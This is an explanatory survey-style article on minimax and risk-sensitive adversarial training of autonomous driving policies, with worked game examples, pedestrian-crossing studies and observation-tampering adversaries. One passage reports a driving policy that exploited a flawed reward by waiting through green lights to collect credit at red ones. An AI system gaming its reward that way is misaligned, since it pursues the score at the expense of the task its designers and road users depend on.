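# Distributionally robust and risk-sensitive alternatives to zero-sum minimax training of driving policies

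## How minimax driving training works and what it assumes

A driving policy is a learned rule that maps what the ego vehicle (the car in training) observes to a planned path or to a driving action, such as steering, accelerating or braking. Engineers can fit a policy to recordings of human drivers or use reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error in a simulator. Minimax training is a variant of reinforcement learning that adds an opponent, the adversary, to the simulator and trains the policy to do as well as possible against the adversary that hurts it most.

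### Learning to drive by trial and error

At each time step $t$ the policy receives an observation $s_t$ and outputs an action $a_t$. The simulator moves the traffic forward and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. Rewards for driving typically encode progress, lane keeping, collision avoidance and comfort, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected return, the average over many simulated drives of the summed reward:

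$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $T$ is the length of the drive, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

The reward can be very simple. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 each time it collides or leaves the road. The episode continues after a crash, so a car that hits something once and still reaches its goal ends with 0.25. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues reward the policy for the share of the route it completes, scale that reward down for offences such as speeding, and end the episode at any collision. Training on 300 million samples from the CARLA driving simulator took them a week on one machine with eight GPUs. They also describe an older, more elaborate reward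 that was badly designed because it gave the car credit for standing still at a red light. Some policies trained with it learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red.

These details matter for what follows, because an adversary in a minimax game works against the reward as written, loopholes included.

### Adding an adversary

Dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary traffic, so a policy trained on it gets little practice at handling them. The usual remedy is to create them deliberately in simulated traffic. The minimax version of this idea comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which studied simulated walking and swimming robots rather than cars. A second learner applied forces to the robot's body, and its reward was the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Pinto and colleagues took the idea from H-infinity control,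 a branch of control theory that treats modelling errors as disturbances from an adversary, and they credit Morimoto and Doya with introducing it to reinforcement learning in 2005.

For driving, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a system named ADV-0, writes the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_\psi)$$

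The adversary's parameters $\psi$ determine how the surrounding vehicles move, and so determine the traffic dynamics $\mathcal{P}_\psi$. The set $\Psi$ contains the adversaries the designer permits. In the formula, a policy's score is its lowest expected return against any permitted adversary, and training searches for the policy with the highest score.

Nobody solves this exactly for a neural network in a traffic simulator. Pinto and colleagues used an alternating loop, and ADV-0 follows the same pattern:

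1. Initialise the driving policy and the adversary.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run a batch of simulated drives, and update the policy to raise its return. Repeat for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the policy fixed, run more drives, and update the adversary to lower that return.
4. Go back to step 2 until neither side changes much or the computing budget runs out.

The order of steps 2 and 3 varies. In ADV-0, the adversary generates vehicle trajectories, at first by imitating recorded traffic. For each scene, it proposes several paths for a nearby car. The system estimates the ego vehicle's return on each path, mostly selects paths with low estimates for training, and shifts the adversary towards the more damaging proposals.

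The 2017 results were encouraging, though less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests. With no disturbance at test time, the best adversarially trained robot beat the best conventionally trained one on two of five tasks, tied on one and fell slightly short on two. Gains were clearer when the test robot's mass or friction differed from those used in training. Pinto and colleagues also found that the adversary's strength must be chosen carefully, because very large forces made learning unstable and an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

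### What kind of game this is

The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's, so the two play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. LaValle (2020), in *9.3 Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, distinguishes this from a game against "nature", a fictitious player with no interests of its own. In a general-sum game, both players can gain, or both can lose, as two drivers do when they collide.

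A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A security strategy gives a player the best result it can guarantee whatever the other players do. In a finite two-player zero-sum game that allows randomised strategies, each player's equilibrium strategy is also a security strategy, and the game's value is the same whether one maximises or minimises first. In a general-sum game, an equilibrium strategy may not be a security strategy, so it may do badly against an opponent who departs from the equilibrium. A security strategy may be far too cautious against an opponent who means no harm.

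Minimax training looks for a security strategy. An exact solution would guarantee the policy at least its minimax score against every adversary in $\Psi$. The guarantee covers real drivers, hostile or not, as long as their behaviour stays inside $\Psi$. It therefore holds even if traffic is not zero-sum, but the policy gives up ordinary performance to obtain it.

### The cut-in example

A small example illustrates that drawback, using invented numbers that later sections reuse. The ego vehicle is driving beside another car and must choose an action before it can tell what the other car will do. A behaviour model, which is learned from driving data and gives probabilities for what other road users will do, covers four possibilities. It gives the last one probability zero because no car in its data ever stood across the lane. The entries under the three actions are losses, so lower is better,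 and minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected return.

| Neighbouring car | Model probability | Maintain speed | Ease off | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 0.989 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Cuts in mildly | 0.010 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Cuts in hard | 0.001 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Stands across the lane | 0 | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| **Expected loss** | | **0.15** | **1.02** | **10** |
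| **Worst loss** | | **100** | **60** | **10** |

The expected loss is 0.010 × 5 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.15 for maintaining speed and 0.989 + 0.010 + 0.020, or about 1.02, for easing off, so the average-case policy maintains speed. The minimax policy is based only on the bottom row, so it brakes hard in every encounter, although the neighbour keeps its lane in 989 out of 1,000.

Even if a simulator staged a million hard cut-ins, enough to estimate each action's loss precisely, maintaining speed would still be the average-case answer, because it has the lowest expected loss when a hard cut-in has a probability of 0.001. Papers on adversarial training often start from the scarcity of dangerous scenes. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) is one example. Scarcity makes it harder to learn the best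 action, which extra practice can fix, whereas the minimax objective changes which action counts as best.

LaValle (2020), in *9.5.3 Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, observes that almost any worst-case decision also minimizes expected loss under some set of probabilities, and asks what justifies those probabilities. In the example, if all remaining encounters are lane keeping, hard braking has the lowest expected loss only when hard cut-ins make up more than about 47% of encounters, or when stationary cars make up more than about 15%. The behaviour model assigns a probability of 0.1% to hard cut-ins and zero to stationary cars.

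The example also shows why the alternating loop can fail to converge. If the policy starts by maintaining speed, the adversary's best reply is a hard cut-in or a stationary car, either of which gives a loss of 100. The policy's best reply to either is to brake hard. Against hard braking, however, all four adversary behaviours give a loss of 10, so all are equally good replies. If the adversary's next update happens to return it to lane keeping, the policy's best reply is to maintain speed again, and the cycle restarts. An equilibrium exists (hard braking against a hard cut-in), but alternating best replies need not stay there.

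Real training has the same weakness. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* that alternating training often works in practice but isn't guaranteed to converge. ADV-0's proof of convergence to a Nash equilibrium applies to an idealised version in which each side solves its own problem exactly. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated walker against an unrestrained adversary. It spent much of its training slumped and nearly motionless, where it had little to learn. When they weakened the adversary in states where the walker was already close to falling, returns rose and varied less between runs. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) train the adversary once against a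 frozen driving policy, then freeze the adversary and train the policy against it, so neither side faces a changing opponent. The drawback is that the adversary was trained to exploit the earlier policy rather than the final one.

### Three choices inside the objective

The minimax formula fixes the adversary's goal, the adversary's permitted behaviour, and the method of averaging outcomes, all of which a designer could set differently.

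The adversary's standard objective is the negative of the ego vehicle's entire reward, so it gains from making the car late or its ride jerky as well as from making it crash. The ADV-0 paper defends this objective because it also exposes failures other than collisions, such as a car stalling at a junction. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the adversary may focus on comfort and efficiency and miss serious failures. They tie their adversary's reward to collisions instead, which makes the game general-sum.

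Permitted behaviour varies even more between systems. Hu and colleagues let their scene-changing network alter the speed of nearby objects, when they appear and the ego vehicle's starting state, each up to a fixed maximum. Fan and colleagues leave the traffic alone and falsify the ego vehicle's observations. Nie and colleagues cap the number of cars that may turn hostile in any one scene. In the cut-in example, the minimax policy depends on which behaviours are permitted. Forbidding only the stationary car leaves worst losses of 100, 20 and 10, so the policy still brakes hard. Forbidding the hard cut-in as well reduces them to 5, 1 and 10, so the policy eases off.

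An adversary with too much freedom can also create scenes from which the policy learns nothing useful. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out that when no action avoids the crash, every action receives about the same large penalty. The policy cannot learn which response was better, and it tends to become overly cautious in general. They therefore require that at least one possible policy could get through each scene safely.

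A subtler restriction limits how far the adversary's traffic may depart from the behaviour model as a whole, and this requires a measure of distance between probability distributions. The KL divergence of a distribution $q$ from the model $p$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Raising the probability of a hard cut-in from 0.001 to 0.010, and lowering that of lane keeping to match, gives a KL divergence of about 0.014 with natural logarithms. Giving the stationary car any probability makes the divergence infinite, because the model assigns that event zero probability, so an adversary under any finite KL limit can never produce it. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, that turns one into the other. If neighbouring rows of the table are one unit apart, the same rise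 in hard cut-ins moves 0.009 of probability two rows, a distance of 0.018, and moving 0.001 from the hard cut-in to the stationary car gives a distance of only 0.001. A Wasserstein limit therefore lets the adversary reach events that the data never contained, but someone has to decide how far apart traffic situations are.

Such a limit puts the average-case and minimax policies at the two ends of one scale. The ego vehicle maintains speed when the limit is zero, because the adversary must use the model's own probabilities, and brakes when there is no limit, because the adversary can put all its probability on the worst row. The distributions within a given limit form an uncertainty set. ADV-0 uses a KL penalty of this sort, and its policies did not become overly cautious. In replayed ordinary traffic they completed 74% of the route on average and crashed in 16% of runs, against 69% and 21%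 for policies trained on replayed traffic alone. The permanent braking in the cut-in example therefore results from leaving the adversary unrestricted, and adversarial training does not have to produce it.

Minimax training uses expected return, which averages over outcomes that vary by chance even when the policy and adversary are both fixed. In the cut-in example, maintaining speed has a mean loss of 0.15 under the model, but one in every thousand encounters ends in a loss of 100. Expected return ranks it level with an action that loses exactly 0.15 every time. An objective such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst fraction of outcomes, would distinguish between them.

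## Deciding whether traffic is a zero-sum game

A zero-sum adversary is rewarded for any collision that hurts the ego vehicle, even one that wrecks its own car. Hardly anyone thinks real drivers have this objective, so the adversary is a bad model of other road users. But it may not need a realistic objective to be useful for finding a policy's weak points.

### The case against the zero-sum model

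*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) gives a hypothetical payoff table for a pedestrian who meets an automated car. Going first is worth 1 and waiting is worth −1, so the payoffs sum to zero if one goes and the other waits. If both wait, each gets −1. If both go, they collide, and the car gets −100 and the pedestrian −1,000. The contest over who goes first is zero-sum on its own, but the full game is not, because both sides want to avoid a crash, which is far worse for each than letting the other go first. With these numbers, the pedestrian should step out only if the car yields with a probability above 99.8%.

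This is a version of the game of Chicken. It has two stable outcomes, one for each side giving way, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur, but conventions do. British rules, for example, give pedestrians priority at a zebra crossing. Custom can also determine the outcome without a rule. According to Scientific American's account of Adam Millard-Ball's game-theoretic model of crosswalks, crossing is riskier where pedestrians customarily wait, which gives them more reason to wait. A zero-sum adversary has no reason to follow a convention, since it gains by breaking one whenever the ego vehicle relies on it.

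Real drivers break conventions too. According to the literature review in *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China*, many drivers fail to yield at marked crossings, and some accelerate to discourage pedestrians from stepping out. But a driver who accelerates is trying to go first, which works only if the pedestrian stays on the kerb, so that driver also wants to avoid a collision.

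Other encounters with a different structure are also not zero-sum. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) model one as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two drivers meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, they pass each other safely. Each is tempted to push on if they expect the other to slow, but if both push on, both have to stop. Both drivers are therefore better off when both slow down than when both push on.

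In *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) also criticize the zero-sum assumption for making background cars in simulators behave unreasonably, such as by rushing into the opposite lane to hit the ego vehicle. Adding more attackers makes the problem worse in dense traffic, because the attackers stop pursuing their own destinations and cars no longer accommodate one another as they normally would.

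### The reply from ignorance

A defender of minimax training can accept all of this, since the minimax guarantee depends on what other road users can do, not on what they want. On this view, the adversary represents LaValle's "nature", and the minus sign in its reward expresses the designer's ignorance of what other people will do. Robust optimisation uses the same device. In *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Shafiee, Aolaritei and Dörfler (2025) describe a fictitious adversary, often pictured as nature, that picks the probabilities the decision-maker will face.

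The defender can add that drivers who want to avoid collisions may still drive dangerously. A driver looking at a phone, for example, may cut in hard. A model in which everyone avoids crashes competently would leave that driver out, whereas minimax training prepares a policy for the manoeuvre whatever its cause.

The reply is logically sound, but it runs into trouble when a designer has to decide which behaviours the adversary may use. If the adversary represents ignorance, it should be free to do anything the designer cannot rule out. In the cut-in example, the minimax policy brakes hard in every encounter until the designer forbids both the stationary car and the hard cut-in. A hard cut-in is physically possible, so a designer who forbids it must hold a belief about either motives (drivers avoid such manoeuvres) or frequencies (such manoeuvres are too rare to matter). The appeal to ignorance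 was supposed to make both kinds of belief unnecessary.

The defender can either let the adversary do everything physically possible and accept a car that brakes all the time, or use knowledge of how people drive to narrow the adversary's choices. In the second case, the quality of the policy depends on that knowledge. The cap that Nie and colleagues place on the number of hostile cars relies on such knowledge, because someone who knew nothing about ten drivers' intentions would have no grounds for assuming that only a few of them are hostile.

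Zhang and colleagues offer a principled way to take the second option. They first train all the cars together, each with its own destination and its own weighting of its interests against those of others, which psychologists call social value orientation. Each car knows the others' weightings. They then freeze this driving behaviour and introduce an adversary that can only feed the background cars false weightings. The game between the adversary and the ego vehicle is still zero-sum, but the adversary can cause harm only by creating misunderstandings between cars that are otherwise trying to reach their destinations. The designer's ignorance is now specifically about other drivers' dispositions. Across 192,000 simulated test episodes, the resulting policy outperformed the alternatives in almost all the traffic it had not trained on. Gui, Luo and colleagues (2026) have since gone further in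 *Beyond Rule-Based Agents*, training the ego vehicle alongside a pool of opponents that adapt to it as it learns.

A second difficulty with treating people as nature is that people, unlike the weather, respond to a car's caution. If a car stops whenever someone might be in its path, pedestrians can learn to walk in front of it, and in a busy place it may stop making progress altogether, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The minimax guarantee still holds, but the car may score little more than the guaranteed minimum. Estimates of how much caution lowers the score will then be too low if they are based on today's traffic, in which most neighbouring vehicles keep their lane.

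### The pedestrian game

To study such reactions, one has to give the other side its own choices and payoffs. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) does this with an automated vehicle that approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The vehicle can maintain speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. Dörfler (2026), a co-author, gives the payoffs in slides for a talk of the same title. Each cell lists the vehicle's payoff first, and higher is better.

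| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle maintains speed** | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| **Vehicle decelerates** | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| **Vehicle stops** | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, the vehicle maintains speed and the family waits. In the second, the vehicle stops and the family crosses. The third is mixed, so both sides randomise. The payoffs imply that the vehicle decelerates with probability 0.55 and stops otherwise, while the family crosses with probability 9/14, or about 0.64.

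The first equilibrium is best for the vehicle, but it is risky because the vehicle's payoff falls from 10 to −50 if the family crosses after all. The second is risky for the family, because a sensor may miss them and the vehicle may not stop.

Security strategies remove the fragility but produce gridlock. The vehicle's worst payoffs are −50, −5 and 0 for its three actions, so it stops. The family's worst payoffs are −1 for waiting and −100 for crossing, so it waits. The vehicle then gets 0 and the family gets −1. If the vehicle slowed down while the family waited, it would earn 9 and the family would be no worse off. But (decelerate, wait) is not a Nash equilibrium, because a vehicle that is certain the family will wait does better by maintaining speed.

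Lanzetti and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept that can reach this middle outcome. Each player expects the other to play an equilibrium strategy but wants protection against limited departures from it. In a strategically robust equilibrium of size $\varepsilon$, each player $i$ chooses a strategy $\bar p^{\,i}$ that satisfies

$$\bar p^{\,i}\in\arg\max_{p^i}\;\min_{\sigma:\,W(\sigma,\,\bar p^{-i})\le\varepsilon}\;U^i(p^i,\sigma)$$

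Here $\bar p^{-i}$ is the other player's equilibrium strategy, $\sigma$ is a strategy the other player might use instead, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two, and $U^i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff. In the pedestrian game any two different actions are one unit apart, so $\varepsilon$ is how much probability the other player may shift between actions. At $\varepsilon=0$ the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium, and at $\varepsilon=1$ it gives security strategies. A limit on KL divergence would not work here, because if the family waits with certainty at equilibrium, the limit would rule out any chance of it crossing the road.

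If the vehicle expects the family to wait, the worst permitted deviation moves $\varepsilon$ of probability to crossing. Maintaining speed is then worth $10-60\varepsilon$, decelerating $9-14\varepsilon$ and stopping 0. Decelerating becomes the best choice once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.022, and stopping becomes the best at about 0.64. If the family expects the vehicle to stop, the worst deviation moves $\varepsilon$ of probability to maintaining speed, so crossing is worth $10-110\varepsilon$. Waiting is worth −1, so it becomes the better choice once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.10.

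Lanzetti and colleagues solve the game numerically and report slightly higher values of $\varepsilon$. (decelerate, wait) replaces (maintain speed, wait) at $\varepsilon=0.03$. The other two equilibria disappear at 0.11, leaving (decelerate, wait) as the only equilibrium up to 0.65, and (stop, wait) replaces it at about 0.66.

Slowing down gives up a little payoff when no family crosses but avoids a large loss when one does. If 3% of families cross, the vehicle's average payoff is about 8.6 if it decelerates and 8.2 if it maintains speed. If 10% cross, the averages are 7.6 and 4. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would slow down, but they base this on the payoffs, not on observations of drivers.

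Awkwardly, the family always waits in their solution. The equilibrium in which the family crosses disappears at a fairly low $\varepsilon$ because the family has so much to lose if the vehicle fails to stop. Yet crossing is the outcome the law prescribes at a zebra crossing. Robustness to each other's mistakes therefore cannot replace right-of-way rules, and a designer would have to build the convention into the payoffs or the expected behaviour.

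### Why the choice of game matters

In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the middle outcome is not available. Suppose the family's payoffs were the negative of the vehicle's, so that the family gained 50 from being hit at full speed. At equilibrium, the vehicle would stop and the family would cross with probability at least 9/14, which is high enough that the vehicle would gain nothing by moving forward.

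Stopping remains optimal if the vehicle guards against deviations of size $\varepsilon$ from the family's equilibrium strategy. When the vehicle stops, that strategy already minimizes the vehicle's payoff, so no deviation can lower it further. No other action beats stopping against the equilibrium strategy, and including deviations in the worst case can only lower that action's value. Stopping is therefore the Nash strategy, the security strategy and the strategically robust strategy at every $\varepsilon$. The same argument holds for any finite two-player zero-sum game.

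The size of the KL limit does change the policy in minimax training, because the uncertainty set there is centred on a behaviour model fitted to real traffic, where most neighbours behave well. Lanzetti and colleagues instead centre their set on the other player's equilibrium strategy, which in a zero-sum game is already as hostile as possible. A designer who wants moderate caution needs a centre at which other road users mostly cooperate. Recorded driving or a general-sum game can supply one, but a zero-sum game cannot.

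In a general-sum game, caution can also benefit every player, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Lanzetti and colleagues give the example of two travellers choosing routes through a network. Adding a link lengthens both journeys at the worst Nash equilibrium, but both become shorter when each traveller guards against the other's deviations.

### How drivers and pedestrians negotiate

If a general-sum game replaces the zero-sum one, people still may not play its equilibrium. In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) linked a driving simulator to a virtual-reality pedestrian laboratory and had each of 32 pairs of strangers negotiate 40 crossings. They told both participants to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but still wanted to stay safe. The car was between three and seven seconds away when the pedestrian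 reached the kerb, and half the crossings had zebra markings.

Kalantari and colleagues compared models that assume a Nash equilibrium with models in which people gradually build up a preference by noisily sampling the payoffs and what the other person might do. Behaviour varied widely between pairs and did not match the Nash equilibrium. The best behavioural model's prediction error was 70% lower than a conventional equilibrium model's at zebra crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones. In their revised payoffs, the risk of going first weighed more heavily on whoever lacked right of way, which is one practical way to build a convention into a game.

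*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested such a negotiation with a real vehicle. The model, Sequential Chicken, treats the two sides' approach to each other as a series of small games in which each side goes fast or slow. It measures every payoff in seconds, so the penalty for a crash is the time a person would give up to avoid one. As the two sides get closer, each becomes more likely to yield, but never certain to. That leaves the vehicle with a small credible threat, which is meant to prevent the freezing robot problem.

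Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of the vehicle. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts that the system recorded, and the vehicle in 43%. Pedestrians became more likely to yield as the collision point approached, much as the model predicts. But in the best fit, a crash was only as bad as losing three seconds, when people should consider a real collision as bad as losing something like millions of seconds.

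The set-up explains much of this. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried a safety operator who could stop it instantly, so participants may mainly have been protecting their personal space. The experiment also had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so it cannot show how much the threat helped.

### Exploitation and deliberate obstruction

The evidence that people take advantage of cautious automated cars is fairly strong, but it points to self-interest more than hostility. Şahin and colleagues had 36 people deliver pizza in virtual reality for small payments, telling them that automated cars would always stop and that human drivers might not. Participants had an estimated 73% probability of jaywalking in front of an automated car and 26% in front of a human-driven one. They could also try to signal the human driver to stop. When the comparison included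 only human drivers who had agreed to stop, the probabilities were nearly equal, at 71% and 72%, so participants were responding to the risk of being hit rather than to the type of driver.

Social setting also affected whether pedestrians crossed. Across both kinds of car, the probability of crossing was 38% for someone alone, 16% with police present and 74% when another pedestrian started to cross. The presence of police would not affect a zero-sum adversary's decision.

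*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's automated cars on real roads with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars in the same recordings. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven ones, and most of the difference remained among cars at similar speeds. Yet gaps of less than 5 metres, the extreme cases a zero-sum adversary would seek out, made up only 9.1% of cut-ins in front of Waymo cars, against 14.4% for human-driven cars.

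Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be deliberately exploiting a car that will give way, or may have correctly judged that its reliable braking makes a shorter gap safe. They cite the higher relative speed of cars cutting in front of Waymo vehicles as support for exploitation. This is weak evidence, because a car that enters a lane faster than the car behind it is pulling away. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) also warns of inaccuracies in the same Waymo dataset, and cites an experiment in which drivers treated automated cars differently only when they could recognise them as automated.

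The tendency to exploit machines may vary by country. Karpus and colleagues had people in Japan and the United States play simple money games online with a human or an artificial partner. In one game, the first player could trust the second, who could then share the gains or take more for themselves. American second players shared with 75% of trusting humans but only 34% of trusting machines. The Japanese figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody in these games risked injury, so the percentages should not be applied to driving. They are still a reason not to assume that nearby road users in every city will treat a cautious car alike.

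Deliberate obstruction comes closest to a zero-sum game, because the person may enjoy the car's delay for its own sake. Şahin and colleagues cite news reports of people harassing automated cars, from making rude gestures to pointing a gun, and note that some companies responded by testing unmarked cars. They also cite a field study in which some people purposely stepped in front of cars that only appeared to be driverless. In an earlier virtual-reality study, teenagers who realised that the cars reacted to them played with the cars by moving back and forth in the road.

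Soni and Fox saw something similar. Their safety operator had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. Most of these people were relying on the vehicle to stop. They wanted to delay it, and a collision would have injured them far more than it damaged the car. An adversary that gains from the ego vehicle's delay but loses heavily in a crash would represent them better than one that gains from both.

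## Giving the adversary its own goals

To simulate someone who wants to delay the ego vehicle but not to be hit, a designer has to drop the negated ego reward and write the adversary a reward of its own. Most proposals fit one formula:

$$r^{\text{adv}} = w_c\,c - w_e\,e + w_g\,g - w_k\,k$$

At each time step, $c$ is 1 if the ego vehicle collides and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is the rest of the ego vehicle's reward (speed, progress, comfort). The adversary's own progress is $g$, and $k$ covers its traffic offences and the damage to its own car. The designer chooses the non-negative weights $w$. If the ego vehicle's reward is $e-\lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a crash, the zero-sum adversary has $w_c=\lambda$ and $w_e=1$, and its other weights are zero. A collision-only adversary has only the $c$ term. An adversary with its own destination also needs the $g$ and $k$ terms. The training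 loop is unchanged, except that each side updates on its own reward.

### A neighbour with somewhere to go

In the cut-in example, suppose the ego vehicle crashes if it maintains speed into a hard cut-in or a stationary car, or if it only eases off before a stationary car. A collision-only adversary responds to maintained speed with a hard cut-in and to easing off with a stationary car, so the ego vehicle loses 100 in the first case and 60 in the second. Braking hard, with a loss of 10, is therefore still its best choice, even with $e$ removed from the adversary's reward.

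Now give the neighbour something to want. It earns 2 for getting into the ego vehicle's lane and 5 for a crash, and it loses 1 for cutting in hard and 10 for blocking the road. Its payoffs are:

| Neighbouring car | Ego maintains speed | Ego eases off | Ego brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts in mildly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cuts in hard | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Stands across the lane | −5 | −5 | −10 |

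Whatever the ego vehicle does, the neighbour gets less from keeping its lane than from a mild cut-in, and less from blocking the road than from a hard cut-in. The neighbour will therefore choose one of the two cut-ins, and against either one the ego vehicle loses less by easing off than by maintaining speed. If the ego vehicle does not maintain speed, the neighbour gets 2 from a mild cut-in and 1 from a hard one. So the neighbour cuts in mildly and the ego vehicle eases off, with a loss of 1.

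The game's only Nash equilibrium is a mild cut-in by the adversary and easing off by the driving policy, and the alternating loop settles there. If the policy maintains speed, the adversary responds with a hard cut-in. The policy then brakes hard, the adversary switches to a mild cut-in, and the policy eases off, after which neither side gains by changing.

The designer allows every behaviour here, including the stationary car, but the weights now limit what the neighbour will do, as the list of permitted behaviours did before. If a crash were worth more than 12 to the neighbour, the neighbour would block the road whenever the ego vehicle eased off, and the loop would cycle again. Choosing 5 rather than 15 is an assumption about how much other drivers mind crashing, which none of the systems below estimates from driving data.

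### Two early attempts

Akifumi Wachi's FailMaker system (2019) already used rewards of this kind. Each simulated road user earned an adversarial reward when the car under test failed, and a personal reward for pursuing its own driving goal. The personal reward encouraged road users to keep driving normally while they tried to make the car fail. The car under test followed fixed rules, so FailMaker was a tool for finding failures and gives no evidence about what a driving policy would learn from such traffic.

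Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a driving policy against an adversary that disturbed the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. The car kept or changed lanes on a straight three-lane road with no other traffic, so a "collision" meant leaving the road.

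Under a zero-sum reward, the adversary nearly always did best by pushing as hard as it could. Ma and colleagues found that the resulting policies became too timid, never recovered from early failures, or overfitted to an opponent that always used full force. To fix this, they kept the negated ego reward but added a bonus of 3 for each of the two disturbances that stayed below the limit. Because the adversary drew its disturbances from a bell curve, it could collect the bonus reliably only by aiming well inside the limit. While the policy was weak, small disturbances did about as much harm as large ones, so the adversary got more reward by keeping them small and collecting the bonus. Pushing harder began to increase its reward only as the policy improved.

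Ma and colleagues combined each reward with both the alternating loop of Pinto and colleagues and fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. The non-zero-sum reward with fictitious self-play did best. In 500 test drives per policy, it never left the road, either under heavy-tailed random disturbances or against a new adversary trained to defeat it. They then changed the car itself by slowing its steering response or altering its axle distances. On the altered car, most of the adversarially trained policies did worse than the conventionally trained one in both reward and safety. The policy trained with the non-zero-sum reward and fictitious self-play was safer than the conventional one and earned only slightly less reward.

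This is better evidence for a restrained adversary than for a self-interested one, since the bonus rewarded only restraint. The new reward was not enough by itself, because the non-zero-sum version also performed poorly overall when trained with the alternating loop. Ma and colleagues trained one network per method, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Adversaries that seek only collisions

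The recent case against zero-sum rewards comes from two overlapping teams, which built IGCARL (Fan and colleagues) and CARRL (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*). Both teams argue that a zero-sum adversary wastes effort on slowing the car or making the ride uncomfortable instead of looking for crashes. Their adversaries receive a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

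Both adversaries tamper with the ego vehicle's observations instead of driving a car. These observations consist of the ego vehicle's own speed and heading and the relative positions and velocities of the six nearest vehicles. In IGCARL, the adversary sees the true observation and picks a target acceleration for the ego vehicle, such as speeding up into oncoming traffic. A 50-step search then finds a small change to the observation, at most $\epsilon$ in each number, that moves the policy's output towards that target. The policy acts on the altered observation. Since the adversary learns by reinforcement learning, it can build up an attack over several time steps. CARRL's adversary also decides when to attack, up to five times in an episode of up to 30 steps.

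The defences differ slightly. IGCARL requires the policy to act alike on true and altered observations. It also requires the policy's actions on true observations to have a low value in the adversary's estimate. This second requirement takes advantage of the collision-only reward, since an adversary that is rewarded only for crashes learns to predict them. CARRL applies a similar consistency requirement, but only at attacked steps, and fills half of each training batch with those steps because they are otherwise scarce.

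Both teams tested their policies on left turns across oncoming traffic in the SUMO simulator. The table gives the percentage of turns completed without a collision. The two systems faced different attacks, so their columns are not comparable.

| Limit on altered observations ($\epsilon$) | IGCARL | Best earlier method | CARRL | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
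| 0.01 | 96.00 | 99.20 | – | – |
| 0.03 | 74.50 | 57.25 | 96.33 | 68.00 |
| 0.05 | 87.17 | 68.17 | 95.60 | 48.17 |
| 0.07 | – | – | 61.33 | 38.67 |

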